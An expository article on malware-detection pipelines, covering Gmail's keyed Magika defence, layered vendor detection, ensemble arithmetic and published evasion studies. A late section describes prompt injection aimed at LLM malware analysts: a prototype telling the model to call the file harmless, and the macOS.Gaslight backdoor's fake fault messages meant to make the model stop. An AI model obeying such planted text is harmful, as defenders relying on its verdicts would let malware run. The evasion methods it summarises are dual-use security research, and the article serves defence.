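Nasr and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who knew everything about it except the key. This attacker trained 512 surrogates, each with its own key and seed, and looked for changes that fooled all of them. With 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. The original attack succeeded 90% of the time with 13 bytes, but it had full access to the model, so the two results aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison is with the secret byte positions, where an attacker with enough surrogates succeeded more than 90% of the time. Some of the 20% may also be ordinary errors, because enough random changes can also mislead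 the model.

The transformation adds less than a microsecond per file, compared with Magika's 6 milliseconds. The researchers published the code for the defence, so its protection depends on keeping Gmail's key and model weights secret, not the method. Cryptographers have followed this principle since Auguste Kerckhoffs stated it in 1883, and *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) had already proposed it for neural networks.

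Earlier keyed defences give some reason for caution. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) reported that an image classifier with a secret key withstood attackers who tried 30 keys of their own or trained a substitute model. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) warned that carefully designed attacks could bypass an earlier key-based defence for images. The published tests of Gmail's version come from its developers.

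Nasr and colleagues acknowledge several ways past their defence. An attacker who obtained the key and the model could mount a white-box attack again. Google could then choose a new key, but it would have to retrain the model, which took just under seven days on one machine for the original Magika. An attacker could also test large numbers of files directly against Gmail, which works better than using surrogates but requires sending the files through Google's servers. Finally, an attacker could change more than 50 bytes, since the researchers found that most common formats have room for more than 1,000 changes that do not affect how the file works.

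The defence was meant to make Magika hard enough to mislead that it would no longer be the weakest part of Gmail's scanning. Nasr and colleagues did not expect to make it unbeatable, since no one has done that for any such model in more than a decade of research. They also wanted to ensure that publishing Magika did not help attackers, and their results are better evidence that they achieved this aim than the first. Whether Magika is still the weakest part depends on how easily an attacker could evade the specialised scanners, which they did not measure.

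### What carries over to endpoint products

Antivirus products also have to identify a file's type before they can scan it properly. In *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, Jana and Shmatikov tested 36 scanners and evaded all of them by exploiting mistakes in how the scanners identified or parsed files. They used simple viruses that the scanners already recognised, without changing the malicious code. Three of their methods also got past Gmail's scanner at the time. The tests date from about 2012 and mostly concerned hand-written rules, so they are weak evidence about current products.

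More recent evidence comes from polyglots, files that are valid in two or more formats. Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Where the Polyglots Are*, cite a test in which four commercial products detected none of 199 malicious files valid both as an image and as a Java program. They suspect the products examined only the harmless image, but could not prove it. They also found 15 real attacks that used polyglots.

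Gmail's secret key would not solve the problem of polyglots, which are files valid in more than one format. Magika returns only one type, so it may correctly identify the harmless format while the malicious one goes unexamined. Koch and colleagues trained a model to report every format a file matches, so that a product can send the file to several scanners. The model's F1 score for recognising all of a file's formats was 99.47%, compared with at most 83.74% for existing tools.

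Endpoint vendors would also have to keep the key on their servers so that nobody could extract it by taking apart the installed product. *Sitatapatra* (2019), which puts secret keys inside neural networks, suggests that a mass-market vendor could divide its devices into several dozen families with different keys. A file built to evade detection on one family would then be less likely to work on the others, but the vendor would have to train and maintain dozens of models.

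The method may be more useful when a vendor runs a large model on its servers and a smaller, related one on customers' machines. An attacker who extracts the small model may be able to use it as a surrogate for the large one, much as the public Magika served as a surrogate for Gmail's version. Transforming the server model's input with a secret key could make attacks prepared on the small model less likely to work on the large one.

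The transformation could reduce accuracy much more in malware detection than in file-type identification. Nasr and colleagues think their method works because file types look very different from one another, and they warn that it could hurt accuracy more where patterns are subtler. A malware detector has to tell malicious programs from harmless ones of the same type, with an error rate far below Magika's 1%. The transformation would also remove the guarantee of a monotonic model, because adding content to a file could lower some of the scrambled values the model receives.

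## Combining models with signatures, behavioural detection and human analysts

Google hardened Magika so that it would no longer be the weakest part of Gmail's scanning, and relied on the scanners behind it for the remaining protection. Endpoint vendors treat their malware models in much the same way. They expect attackers to evade any single detector, so they use layered detection, combining different kinds of detector so that one can catch what another misses. The protection this gives depends on how files move between the layers and how often the layers miss the same files.

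### How four vendors order their layers

Microsoft's current documentation lists sixteen detection engines for Defender, eight on the customer's machine and eight on Microsoft's servers. The engines on the machine run first. Small models for particular file types, an emulator and heuristics (rules that describe suspicious traits rather than one known file) examine a file before it opens. Other engines monitor what a program does once it runs, scan its memory and inspect network traffic. Defender refers unknown files to the slower engines on the servers, as it did with Bad Rabbit.

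Several engines work in pairs. The behaviour monitor on the customer's machine follows fixed rules. A suspicious sequence of actions triggers models on the servers, which analyse the whole process tree, meaning the program, whatever launched it and whatever it launched. Microsoft pairs its script and command-line scanners with cloud models in a similar way. The design has changed little since 2019. Microsoft's *Inside out*, that year's version of the list, contains all sixteen engines except the command-line pair.

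Verdicts from the slowest layer, the sandbox, also feed the fastest, which matches file hashes. After the sandbox had identified Bad Rabbit, Microsoft's servers needed only the file's hash to block it for later customers.

Kaspersky's sixth layer applies heuristics to logs of what a program does, and its seventh is a deep-learning model of behaviour. Kaspersky says the model needs to analyse only a few instructions and keeps a high detection rate even during long periods without updates.

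CrowdStrike uses signatures late in the process. Its sensor, the program on the customer's machine, flags suspicious files with behavioural heuristics and machine-learning models, and uploads them if the customer has switched on the relevant policy. CrowdStrike's servers then examine each file's structure and run it in a sandbox. They also match it against more than 5,000 rules in YARA, a language for describing patterns in files, and search for related files among 8.5 billion stored samples. Because a model has already raised the suspicion, a signature mainly identifies the malware's family.

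Bitdefender's machine-learning layer, HyperDetect, works before programs run, and customers can set it to permissive, normal or aggressive in each of five detection areas. Files that need more analysis pass through a filter, which removes those not worth running, and then go to a cloud sandbox. Advanced Threat Control then scores running programs continuously. According to Bitdefender's *Welcome to GravityZone*, it is meant to catch threats that evade the heuristic engine.

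| Vendor | Before the file runs, on the machine | On the vendor's servers | While the program runs | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Small models, heuristics, emulation | Models for descriptions and full files, sandbox | Fixed rules, memory scans, cloud-side behaviour models | Optional expert service |
| Kaspersky | Similarity hashes, decision trees | Detection records, sandbox | Log heuristics, neural network | Analysts study sandbox logs |
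| CrowdStrike | Machine-learning models | File analysis, sandbox, YARA rules | Behavioural heuristics | Optional managed service |
| Bitdefender | HyperDetect, heuristics, emulation | Sandbox | Process scoring | Optional managed service |

These descriptions belong in the second grade of evidence because the vendors say they have deployed the layers but give no results. They explain what each layer is for, but not how much malware it stops after the others have failed.

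### When layers miss the same files

Bitdefender's *GravityZone Platform* assumes that "every individual security layer can fail" and argues that an attacker would have to bypass several independent controls at once. This argument holds only if the controls really are independent.

Suppose that three layers miss 40%, 30% and 20% of malware. The share that gets past all three is

P(all miss) = P(1 misses) × P(2 misses | 1 missed) × P(3 misses | 1 and 2 missed),

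where the vertical bar means "given that". If the layers fail independently, the second misses 30% of the files that got past the first, just as it misses 30% of all malware. If it is blind to the same files, it does much worse on them. The second layer misses 30 files in every 100, and if all 30 are among the 40 that the first layer missed, it misses 75% of what reaches it.

| How the misses overlap | Calculation | Malware missed | Out of 10,000 malicious files |
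|---|---|---|---|
| All three layers are independent | 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.20 | 2.4% | 240 |
| The first two miss the same files, and the third is independent | 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.20 | 6% | 600 |
| All three miss the same files | 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.67 | 20% | 2,000 |

Detection layers that all miss the same malware do no better together than the best one alone. A vendor can therefore gain more from adding a weak layer with different blind spots than a strong one that duplicates an existing layer. If the existing layer misses 20% of malware, adding an independent layer that misses 60% cuts the total missed to 12%, while adding one that misses the same 20% leaves the total unchanged.

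Detection layers can fail together for several ordinary reasons. Packing hides evidence from every static model, wherever the model runs. Models trained on the same wrong labels make the same mistakes, and a computer without an internet connection loses all its cloud-side layers.

Attackers also deliberately make layers miss the same files. The 40% and 30% miss rates describe ordinary malware. If both of those layers are static and a criminal packs a file until neither recognises it, their miss rates for that file are close to 100%, so the combined miss rate is close to the third layer's 20%.

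The order of the layers matters too, because a confident early verdict ends the inspection. Suppose the first layer misses 40% of malware, wrongly clearing a quarter of that and sending the rest to the servers. Then 10% of all malware never reaches the second layer. The second layer receives the other 30% and misses 30% of it, or 9% of all malware, so 19% runs. An independent third layer that misses a fifth of that leaves 3.8% undetected, compared with 2.4% if every file had gone through every layer.

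Adding a detection layer can increase false alarms even if the layer catches no new malware. If three layers can each block a file and each has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, together they could wrongly flag up to about 30 of 990,000 harmless files, compared with about 10 for a single layer.

### Microsoft's stacked ensemble

In their 2018 Black Hat talk, Parikh and colleagues described how Microsoft tried to make its models fail differently and then combine them. They used a stacked ensemble and recommended making the models that feed it, called base models, differ in four respects: their features, their learning algorithms, their training data and their optimisation settings. The talk listed nine:

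| What the base model examines | Learning method | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of Windows program files | Decision trees | over 10,000 |
| Attributes defined by researchers | Boosted trees | over 190,000 |
| Behaviour | Boosted trees | over 6 million |
| Similarity hashes, first type | Random forest | over 512 |
| Similarity hashes, second type | Linear model | over 10 million |
| Static, dynamic and contextual data | Averaged perceptron (a linear model) | over 16 million |
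| Researchers' attributes and similarity hashes | Averaged perceptron | over 12 million |
| Emulation of the file | Deep neural network | over 150,000 |
| Behaviour in the sandbox | Deep neural network | over 10 million |

The models on the list are varied but not independent. Three of the nine use similarity hashes and two use the researchers' attributes, so a change that defeats one of these models may also defeat others that use the same kind of input.

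Parikh and colleagues combined the models' outputs in two ways. Boolean stacking gives the ensemble only each model's yes-or-no verdict, while logistic stacking gives it the probabilities. A small attack in central and western Canada shows why the difference matters. For one malicious script, a similarity-hash model gave a probability of 0.06, a JavaScript model 0.52 and the model based on researchers' attributes 0.64. All three were well below the 90% that Defender required by default in the Bad Rabbit case, but the ensemble scored the script at 0.91.

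Microsoft did not publish the ensemble's weights, but invented ones show how this can happen. Let the total be

t = −4 + 1 × (hash score) + 5 × (JavaScript score) + 6 × (researcher score),

and convert it to a probability with 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), as in logistic regression. The script's total is −4 + 0.06 + 2.60 + 3.84 = 2.5, which gives 0.92. Two moderate suspicions that rest on different evidence add up to a confident verdict. With Boolean stacking and a 90% cutoff, all three inputs would be 0 and the script would look harmless.

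An ensemble that adds up weak evidence can miss a malicious script if one piece of that evidence disappears. With the same weights, if the attacker alters the script until the JavaScript model gives it 0.10, the total falls to 0.4 and the probability to 0.60, so the script runs.

Another file from the Canadian attack is weaker support for stacking. Three base models scored it below 0.10, but the researchers' model scored it 0.99 and the ensemble 0.91. A rule that let the researchers' model block files on its own would have stopped it.

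Many base models have no verdict on a given file, since a PDF model, for example, can't score a script. Microsoft kept these files in the training data and added inputs recording which verdicts were missing. It also added each file's distance from the centres of clusters of similar files. In one example, the only two base verdicts shown in the talk were both "clean", with scores of 0.01 and 0.07, yet the ensemble's score was 0.92. The pattern of missing verdicts and the file's position among known files must sometimes strongly affect the ensemble's score.

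Parikh and colleagues then tested whether useless models would confuse the ensemble. They added up to ten classifiers that gave random answers and trained it again:

| Random classifiers added | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.18% | 0.87% |
| 4 | 96.04% | 0.89% |
| 10 | 95.85% | 0.91% |

The loss from random noise is small, about 33 more missed files in every 10,000 malicious ones. But random noise is easy to handle, because training gives little weight to inputs that predict nothing. An attacker instead lowers the score of a model that the ensemble has learned to trust. Parikh and colleagues also tested this by compromising one of the base classifiers, and reported that the ensemble was robust at a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate is a thousand times the 1 in 100,000 at which Kaspersky tested its network, and the test did not cover attacks that lower several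 scores at once.

The talk also included a warning about label leakage when measuring ensembles. In an hour of live traffic, the ensemble appeared to detect 92.2% of malware, but some of its features were so closely tied to the labels that they revealed them. After the team filtered out the known leaks, the detection rate was 82.0%, and the false-positive rate had risen from 0.26% to 0.37%. Parikh and colleagues did not state whether they had removed such leaks before the test with random classifiers.

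In production, the ensemble accounted for 12% of Defender's cloud blocks. Windows programs made up 68% of the files it blocked, shortcuts 11%, and documents and macros 8%. The 12% share doesn't measure how much malware only the ensemble would have stopped, because another engine might have blocked some of the same files a moment later. Microsoft still lists stacked ensembles in its documentation.

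### What behaviour adds, and where it fails

Base models that examine a file before it runs all share a weakness, because the attacker controls everything in the file. New ransomware often arrives in a custom-made packer, and Kaspersky says that scanning a well-made sample before it runs will not detect it. To do harm, however, the program has to act, for example by reading and overwriting documents or running code inside another program's memory.

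Behavioural detection strengthens the combination because it supplies different evidence. It also covers attacks in which no file looks suspicious. Bitdefender scores every running program regardless of its certificate, so a valid digital signature of the kind LockerGoga carried doesn't improve its score. Microsoft Defender's anomaly detection looks for programs and downloads that fit no known pattern. Microsoft reports that it began blocking the malware in a compromised version of 3CX, a business phone program, four days before the attack appeared on VirusTotal.

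Behavioural detection identifies a malicious program only after it has started. The Bad Rabbit ransomware ran on nine computers before the sandbox produced its verdict. Microsoft suggested that customers could give its servers more time to examine a new file before it opens, or protect chosen folders from changes by unauthorised programs. Kaspersky backs up the data that a suspicious program touches and restores it if the program proves malicious. Bitdefender does the same without relying on the backup copies that Windows keeps, so its recovery still works if an attacker has deleted them. Backups let customers recover encrypted files but do not undo data theft.

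Malware can also avoid doing anything malicious while it is being tested. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) examines a prototype that checked for several signs of a virtual machine, the kind of simulated computer on which sandboxes run. Monitoring behaviour on a real user's machine avoids this problem, but by then the malware has reached a victim.

Some attackers use almost no malware and rely instead on administrative tools already on the computer, so their activity is hard to distinguish from a technician's. To counter this, Bitdefender learns what each user normally does, which takes 30 to 60 days, or minutes if endpoint records already exist. It then uses more than 750 rules to block particular actions. This limits what an attacker can do, but it depends on the user's habits being harmless during the learning period.

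Tampering with the sensor is worse because it can remove several layers at once. Bitdefender describes attackers who load a legitimate but vulnerable driver, a program with deep access to the operating system, and use it to shut down security software. Eight of Defender's sixteen engines run on the customer's machine, and the cloud-side behaviour models start only when the machine reports something suspicious. In the example with three independent layers, losing the behavioural layer raises the share of missed malware from 2.4% to 12%. The tampering tool has to get onto the machine and run first, which gives the earlier layers a chance to catch it. Vendors also build tamper protection into their products, but Bitdefender's overview includes no figure for how often its own works.

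### Analysts, human and automated

Vendors send files that no automatic layer can settle to human analysts. Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Bitdefender also sell services in which analysts watch a customer's systems. These services make the software harder to evaluate. Microsoft advises customers who commission a simulated attack to run it once without human analysts and once with them, because otherwise they cannot tell whether the software or the analysts stopped it.

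Human analysis is slow. CrowdStrike estimates that running a file in a sandbox takes about 15 minutes or more and that taking one apart by hand takes hours. It says that customers leave many suspicious files unanalysed. Vendors have begun to use systems built on large language models for some of this work.

Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, published in August 2025, describes a prototype that does the work of a reverse engineer, a specialist who reconstructs what a program does from its compiled code. Project Ire works in stages:

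1. Standard tools identify the file's type and structure and map the paths that execution can take through its code.
2. A language model goes through the important functions, calling decompilers (tools that turn compiled code back into something readable) and other software as it needs them.
3. The system stores each finding in a log, which Microsoft calls a chain of evidence.
4. A validator compares the claims in the draft report with that evidence and with statements from human experts.
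5. The system writes a final report and classifies the file as malicious or harmless.

Project Ire analysed a piece of malware built to shut down antivirus programs. It correctly found the code that did this but wrongly identified another function as a defence against debugging. The validator flagged the second finding as unsupported.

Microsoft tested the prototype twice:

| Files | Flagged files that were malicious | Malware detected | Harmless files flagged |
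|---|---|---|---|
| Public collection of Windows drivers | 98% | 83% | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 files awaiting expert review | 89% | 26% | 4% |

The second test is more informative because no other automated tool at Microsoft could classify its files at the time. It therefore measures a layer's miss rate on what the other layers leave over, which is the quantity used in the dependence arithmetic. Project Ire missed 74% of the malware in this test, against 17% in the driver test. The two sets contain different kinds of files, so the difficulty of the second set does not explain the whole gap, but using the 17% figure in a calculation for the whole product would greatly overstate what Project Ire adds. Even so, detecting a quarter of the malware that the other tools could not classify is a real gain.

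The figures imply that about 55% of the files in the second test were malicious, so the queue was already rich in malware. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, a million ordinary files, 1% of them malicious, would produce 2,600 correct detections and 39,600 false alarms. Project Ire is therefore suited to the end of the pipeline, where it can shorten the experts' queue, rather than the front. Microsoft said it would use the prototype within its Defender organisation for threat detection and software classification. It also said Project Ire had built a strong enough case against one sample from an advanced hacking group to justify blocking it automatically, and Defender now blocks that sample.

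Two further reports offer only anecdotal evidence. In Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, said the system had several times contradicted a human expert and turned out to be right. He did not say how often the expert was right. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* covers a variant of a known backdoor, a program that gives an attacker remote access. On 28 May 2026, one of 72 engines on VirusTotal flagged the file, and a week later seven of 70 did. Project Ire called it malicious in a single run, without information about where the file came from. But Microsoft's staff had found the file by searching for behaviour that matched a published report on the backdoor, so they had good reason to expect that verdict.

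CrowdStrike introduced its malware analysis agent in 2025 and now sells it to subscribers of its premium threat-intelligence service. The agent co-ordinates file analysis, sandboxing, YARA rules and sample search, then writes a report with a confidence score. It can also act on the result by isolating affected computers, blocking the attacker's servers and searching for earlier infections.

CrowdStrike gives no accuracy figure for the agent. It cites the 2025 evaluation by MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that runs simulated attacks against security products, in which its platform achieved 100% detection with no false positives. CrowdStrike says that "the same core technologies" played a central role, but not that MITRE tested the agent. CrowdStrike reports over 98% accuracy for a different product, which sorts security alerts. It measured this against its own analysts' decisions, so the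 figure is how often the software's decisions matched theirs, including when the analysts were wrong.

### Malware that addresses the analyst

Attackers have started to plant text in malware to influence the language models that analyse it, a technique called prompt injection. In June 2025, Check Point Research found a prototype containing an instruction to declare the file harmless. The researchers tested the code on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the instruction. The researchers judged the attempt crude and expected more sophisticated ones.

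A more elaborate attempt appeared within a year. *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), by SentinelOne's research team SentinelLABS, describes a Mac backdoor that the team links to North Korea with high confidence. The backdoor contains 38 fake messages that imitate faults in the analysis system, apparently to make a language model cut its analysis short or refuse to continue. SentinelLABS did not test whether the messages work. No static engine on VirusTotal detected the file when the team wrote its report.

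Text planted in a file can mislead a model without containing an instruction. The LOTUSLITE variant contained the name of a hacking group in plain view, and Microsoft noted that such a string could bias a model's verdict. It also had misleading function names, which suggested abilities the code may not have. Project Ire reported the names as suspicious without claiming the program could do what they implied. That was the right response to this file, but Microsoft has not published a test of the system on a set of files designed to mislead it.

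SentinelLABS advises developers to treat everything inside a sample as hostile data, never as instructions, and to be ready to withhold some of it from the model. Withholding text can deprive the model of useful information, because text in a program is often good evidence of what it does. Project Ire's validator offers partial protection by checking claims against evidence from the code, although some of that evidence also comes from the language model's own reading.

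The harm a successful injection can do depends on the rest of the pipeline. If the agent only writes a report for a human expert, a false "harmless" verdict may delay the expert or mislead one who is in a hurry. If the agent can isolate computers by itself, text that provokes a false alarm could disrupt a business. With fabricated faults like those in macOS.Gaslight, the outcome depends on what the product does when an analysis ends without a verdict. Defender let Bad Rabbit run when the evidence against it fell short of the threshold. A product that treats an abandoned analysis the same way would let the attacker's file run too, whereas one that holds the file for a person to review would make the planted messages a reason for suspicion.

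## What measurements show about layered detection under attack

Vendors publish the order of their detection layers but not how many altered files each layer stops. Researchers have therefore built open systems that resemble commercial products, attacked them and counted what got past each layer. The most detailed results come from OBELISK, an imitation of a commercial pipeline published by Ponte and colleagues in September 2026.

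### A pipeline that outsiders can attack

OBELISK examines a Windows program in up to three layers:

1. *Signatures.* YARA rules from public collections identify known malware, and an allowlist of 2,648 hashes identifies files that come with Windows. The researchers discarded every rule that raised a false alarm on their training data, which left 236.
2. *A static model.* Boosted trees score the program from features of the file.
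3. *A behavioural model.* An emulator imitates Windows, runs the program and records what it does. A neural network called Nebula then scores the record.

The researchers trained the models on 71,505 malicious and 28,707 harmless programs and tested them on 17,495 malicious and 19,809 harmless ones. They set every version of the system to a false-positive rate of about 1%.

The versions differ mainly in how many files the static model settles alone. In the standard version, the static model blocks any file that scores above its threshold and passes all the others to the emulator. The faster versions use two thresholds, set by a number δ. If p is the static model's estimate of the probability that a file is malicious, the system

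- allows the file if p ≤ δ,
- blocks it if p ≥ 1 − δ, and
- emulates it if p lies in between.

The researchers tried twelve values of δ, from 0.0001 to 0.037. A file with a 2% probability of being malicious goes to the emulator at the smallest value, but runs without further checks at the largest. They combined each value with three training arrangements. In the first, both models learned from all the data. In the second, the static model learned only from files that the signatures had not recognised. The third kept that restriction and also trained the behavioural model only on files about which the static model was unsure. With the standard version, that makes 37 configurations.

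The shortcuts only slightly reduced detection of ordinary malware. The version with the largest δ and the least training data still detected about 96% of it, even though its behavioural model was trained on 3,373 reports instead of 67,611. The standard version took more than 4 seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as most of the others, because nearly every harmless program went through the emulator. At that speed, a vendor whose products check 1,000,000 files a day would need 46 days on the researchers' workstation to process each day's files. Microsoft allows its local models a few milliseconds. A commercial product therefore has to let its early layers clear most files, so an attacker can evade the whole system by fooling one early layer.

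### Signatures against altered files

For the attack, the researchers took 700 malicious programs from the test set, 100 from each of seven types of malware, and added harmless content to them. They altered each program in several ways, and counted an attack as successful if any version got past the whole system. In the standard version, the number of attacks that the signatures stopped depended on whether the attacker had read them:

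| What the attacker had | Attacks that signatures stopped |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only the static model | about 75% |
| The signatures, with or without the static model | about 25% |

Signatures can stop altered files by matching either part of the original malware, which added content normally leaves in place, or the added content itself. An attacker who has the rules can avoid matches on the added content, and that accounts for the drop.

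The remaining 25% is close to the share of unaltered malware that public rules catch. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, tested about 2,700 public rules, which detected 24% of the malware in their main collection and 34% of the malware gathered a few months later. Adding more harmless content to the malware sometimes made it easier to detect. For example, one rule had an exception for a particular legitimate program, but the attack copied only fragments of that program, so the exception did not apply and the rule flagged the file.

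These matches are partly luck, and an attacker who obtains the rules can avoid them. OBELISK's rules are public. Vendors' own rules usually are not, but many are stored on customers' machines, where Chester recovered rules from every major endpoint vendor. For a determined attacker, 25% is therefore the more realistic figure.

OBELISK's percentages count the layer that stopped a file first. A signature match ends the inspection, so the other layers never saw those files and might have caught some of them. To measure what a layer adds, researchers have to remove it and repeat the attack. Ponte, Trizna and colleagues (2024), in *SLIFER*, had done this with an earlier pipeline of public rules, MalConv, boosted trees and Nebula. They altered 1,000 malicious programs in two ways until the boosted trees missed them, which produced 388 evasive files by one method and 469 by the other. They then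 gave those files to the whole system:

| Version of SLIFER | Detected of the 388 files | Detected of the 469 files |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 86% | 87% |
| Without the behavioural model | 76% | 80% |
| Without signatures | 71% | 77% |

Removing the signatures reduced detection more than removing the behavioural model did. Twenty of the 388 files matched no rule before the attack but matched one afterwards. Other rules stopped matching because the altered files no longer met conditions that the rule writers had added to prevent false alarms. A rule without such conditions resists added content, as a monotonic model does, because adding content cannot remove the pattern the rule matches.

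The attack got 388 of 1,000 malicious programs past the boosted trees, but the full pipeline missed only 14% of those, or about 54. Part of that improvement came from accepting more false alarms. In the collection the attacked files came from, the boosted trees alone flagged 0.28% of harmless programs, while the full pipeline flagged 6.4%. At 990,000 harmless files a day, the pipeline's rate would mean about 63,000 false alarms. When the researchers reset the thresholds to give similar false-positive rates, the boosted trees detected 95% of ordinary malware in that collection, and the full pipeline detected 92% with slightly fewer false alarms. The layers helped against altered files, but at a comparable false-positive rate they did not clearly improve on one good model for ordinary malware.

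Hand-written rules also set a minimum false-positive rate, because they have no threshold to adjust as a model does. In the 2025 study, the public rules flagged just under 1% of harmless files, about 8,900 of 990,000, and adjusting the model behind them could not reduce that number. Ponte and colleagues list not having filtered the rules for accuracy among the study's limitations. For OBELISK, they later discarded every rule that raised a false alarm, which removed nearly all of the rules' false positives.

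Rules that target a particular attack can flag many harmless programs and become less effective when the attack changes. *PhantomCall* (2026) describes an attack that evaded three research detectors with 85% to 100% of the files tried. Simple rules for recognising the altered files caught them all but also flagged 9.5% to 17.4% of harmless programs. A small change to the attack then weakened the rule that had raised the fewest false alarms.

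### The behavioural layer

In the open pipelines, the behavioural model contributed much less than would be expected from the fact that adding harmless data to a file does not change what the program does. Such a model should detect the altered file as easily as the original.

Part of the reason is that the behavioural model, Nebula, was weak even on unaltered files. In SLIFER, Nebula alone detected 47% of the 388 original malware files and 45% of the altered ones. On ordinary malware, adding Nebula raised the pipeline's detection rate from 88% to 89% on one collection and left it unchanged on the other, while false alarms rose on both.

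The emulator also failed to produce a usable report for 45% of the files in the newer collection. The researchers set the pipeline to let such files run, because blocking them raised the false-positive rate to 26%. About half of the altered files that got past SLIFER did so because the analysis had failed and the default verdict was "harmless". Some other files received a different score each time the emulator ran them.

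In OBELISK, the behavioural model helped only when it was trained on all the data. The version trained on 3,373 reports stopped almost none of the attacks that got past the signatures and the static model. Its large δ made this worse, because altered files that the static model scored as very probably harmless never reached the emulator. The 2025 study had found that a pipeline whose static model was trained on fewer files could match a model trained on all of them. OBELISK confirmed this for ordinary malware, but the versions with less training data were the least robust under attack.

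The standard version, which passed every unresolved file to the emulator, was the most robust against almost every kind of attacker. The faster versions did best with an intermediate δ. The best of those with both models trained on reduced data lost, on average, less than 10% of the standard version's detection under attack. Vendors can therefore recover much of the speed and keep most of the protection, but results on ordinary malware are a poor guide to choosing the setting. Attacks also slowed the system, because enlarged files take longer to examine and files that evade the first two layers always need the emulator. Ponte and colleagues suggest that an attacker might exploit this to overload the behavioural layer.

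Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that OBELISK falls short of a commercial product in several ways, most of which probably make it look stronger than it is. They attacked only the signatures and the static model, because they found no stable public tool for attacking behavioural models. They did not optimise the altered files against the complete system, because each attempt would have had to wait for the emulator. An attacker who did both would succeed at least as often. They excluded files that the emulator could not analyse from the results, although a product has to decide about every file, and they did not control for packing.

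Other differences favour commercial products. They monitor programs on real computers, which avoids emulation errors, and they have far more training data than Nebula did. The weakness of OBELISK's behavioural layer is therefore poor evidence that Microsoft's or Kaspersky's is weak. The false-positive rate is the hardest difference to account for, because nobody has published a test of a whole pipeline under attack at the much lower rates that vendors use.

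### How little a static verdict can rest on

In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source scanner ClamAV and ten commercial products, including Microsoft Defender, Kaspersky, ESET and McAfee. They used a system called AVHunter to find which bytes of a malicious file each product's static verdict depended on. On average across the eleven products, 93.26% of the verdicts depended on fewer than 20 bytes, in files of up to 1 megabyte. Changing those bytes was enough for the scanner to miss the malware.

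A pattern this compact looks like a signature. This can be checked for ClamAV, because its signatures are public. The researchers could locate the matching signature for 96.64% of the malicious files, and in 97.39% of those cases it overlapped with the bytes they had found. It is plausible that the commercial products also matched signatures, but this is unproven because their rules are private. A neural network can also depend on very few bytes. Nasr and colleagues, for example, misled Magika by changing thirteen bytes.

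AVHunter's results also show that signatures are good at resisting alterations that leave the critical bytes alone. Two general-purpose attacks, which did not use the researchers' knowledge of those bytes, evaded the eleven products with only 9.43% and 20.87% of files on average. Files altered at the places AVHunter had identified evaded the products 83.78% of the time. OBELISK's signatures failed in a similar way once the attacker had read them.

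When a change to a file breaks a signature, the rest of the static scan, including any model that runs on the customer's machine, can still catch the file. In these tests it usually did not. Either the local models did not recognise well-known malware, or the scan that the researchers ran did not use everything in the product.

Yang and colleagues chose products whose command-line scanners behaved like their normal interfaces, and used separate offline tools for two products. They tested only static detection, so their 93.26% figure covers verdicts on files that had not been run. They acknowledge that behavioural or cloud analysis might still catch the altered files.

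The choice of malware matters as much. Three quarters of the 120,573 malicious files came from two public research collections released in 2020 and 2021, and many of the others came from public sharing services. Vendors have had years to write signatures for such files. Products check signatures first because this takes the least computation, so a product that recognises old malware by its signature may never run its models on the file. New malware has no signature yet, so another layer has to detect it, and the 93.26% figure doesn't measure how well that layer works.

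Yang and colleagues retested seven of the products after three months and again after seven. The altered files still evaded them nearly as often, with the evasion rate falling by an average of 7.26 percentage points over the seven months. The rate changed most for Microsoft Defender, by 16.08 points. The researchers needed an average of 67 scans per malicious file to find the critical bytes, and most of the products set no strict limit on scanning. A limit would have to be tight to stop this kind of testing, and a product that scans files offline may be unable to enforce one.

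The decisive bytes can also cause false alarms. When the researchers put short stretches of them into harmless programs, nine of the eleven products began to flag those programs, 81.33% of the time on average. An attacker could use such files to corrupt the training data that vendors share. Yang and colleagues suggest that vendors make the decisive bytes harder to find and less useful by updating signatures more often and choosing at random among several independent sets of patterns.

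### Testing commercial products with files made for public models

In an older kind of test, researchers alter malware until a public research model misses it, then run commercial products on the altered files. They don't need to know how the products work, and the test shows more closely than one on an open pipeline what a criminal with a surrogate model could do.

Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020), in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, altered 200 malicious files in this way and uploaded them to VirusTotal. Of the 70 engines there, an average of 46.56 had detected each original file, and 34.50 detected the altered version. As a comparison, the researchers also added 50 kilobytes of random data to each original, after which 40.80 engines detected it. They reported nine well-known products separately without naming them, and four of the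 nine show how differently the products behaved:

| Product | Original files detected | With random data added | With harmless content chosen to fool the public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5% | 85.5% | 30.5% |
| 3 | 85.0% | 46.0% | 43.5% |
| 5 | 83.5% | 79.0% | 73.0% |
| 9 | 67.0% | 54.5% | 16.5% |

Demetrio and colleagues reasonably suggest that products such as 1 and 9 use static machine-learning models, which would explain why well-chosen content fooled them much more often than random data. Product 3, by contrast, lost 39 points to random data and hardly any more to the chosen content. For those files, any change seems to have been enough to break detection, which suggests that the product relied on a hash or another exact match. But size may account for part of the difference between random and chosen content, because the chosen content was usually much larger than 50 kilobytes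 in the study's other experiments.

Song, Li and colleagues (2020), in *MAB-Malware*, installed three leading products on their own virtual machines and attacked the static scanners directly. Their method evaded two public models with 74.4% and 97.7% of files. It evaded the commercial scanners with at most 48.3%, according to *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (Kozák, Jureček and colleagues, 2023). Changing a single byte was enough to evade the commercial scanners with 33, 32 and 3 of the 1,000 files tested, while changes that small had almost no effect on the public models.

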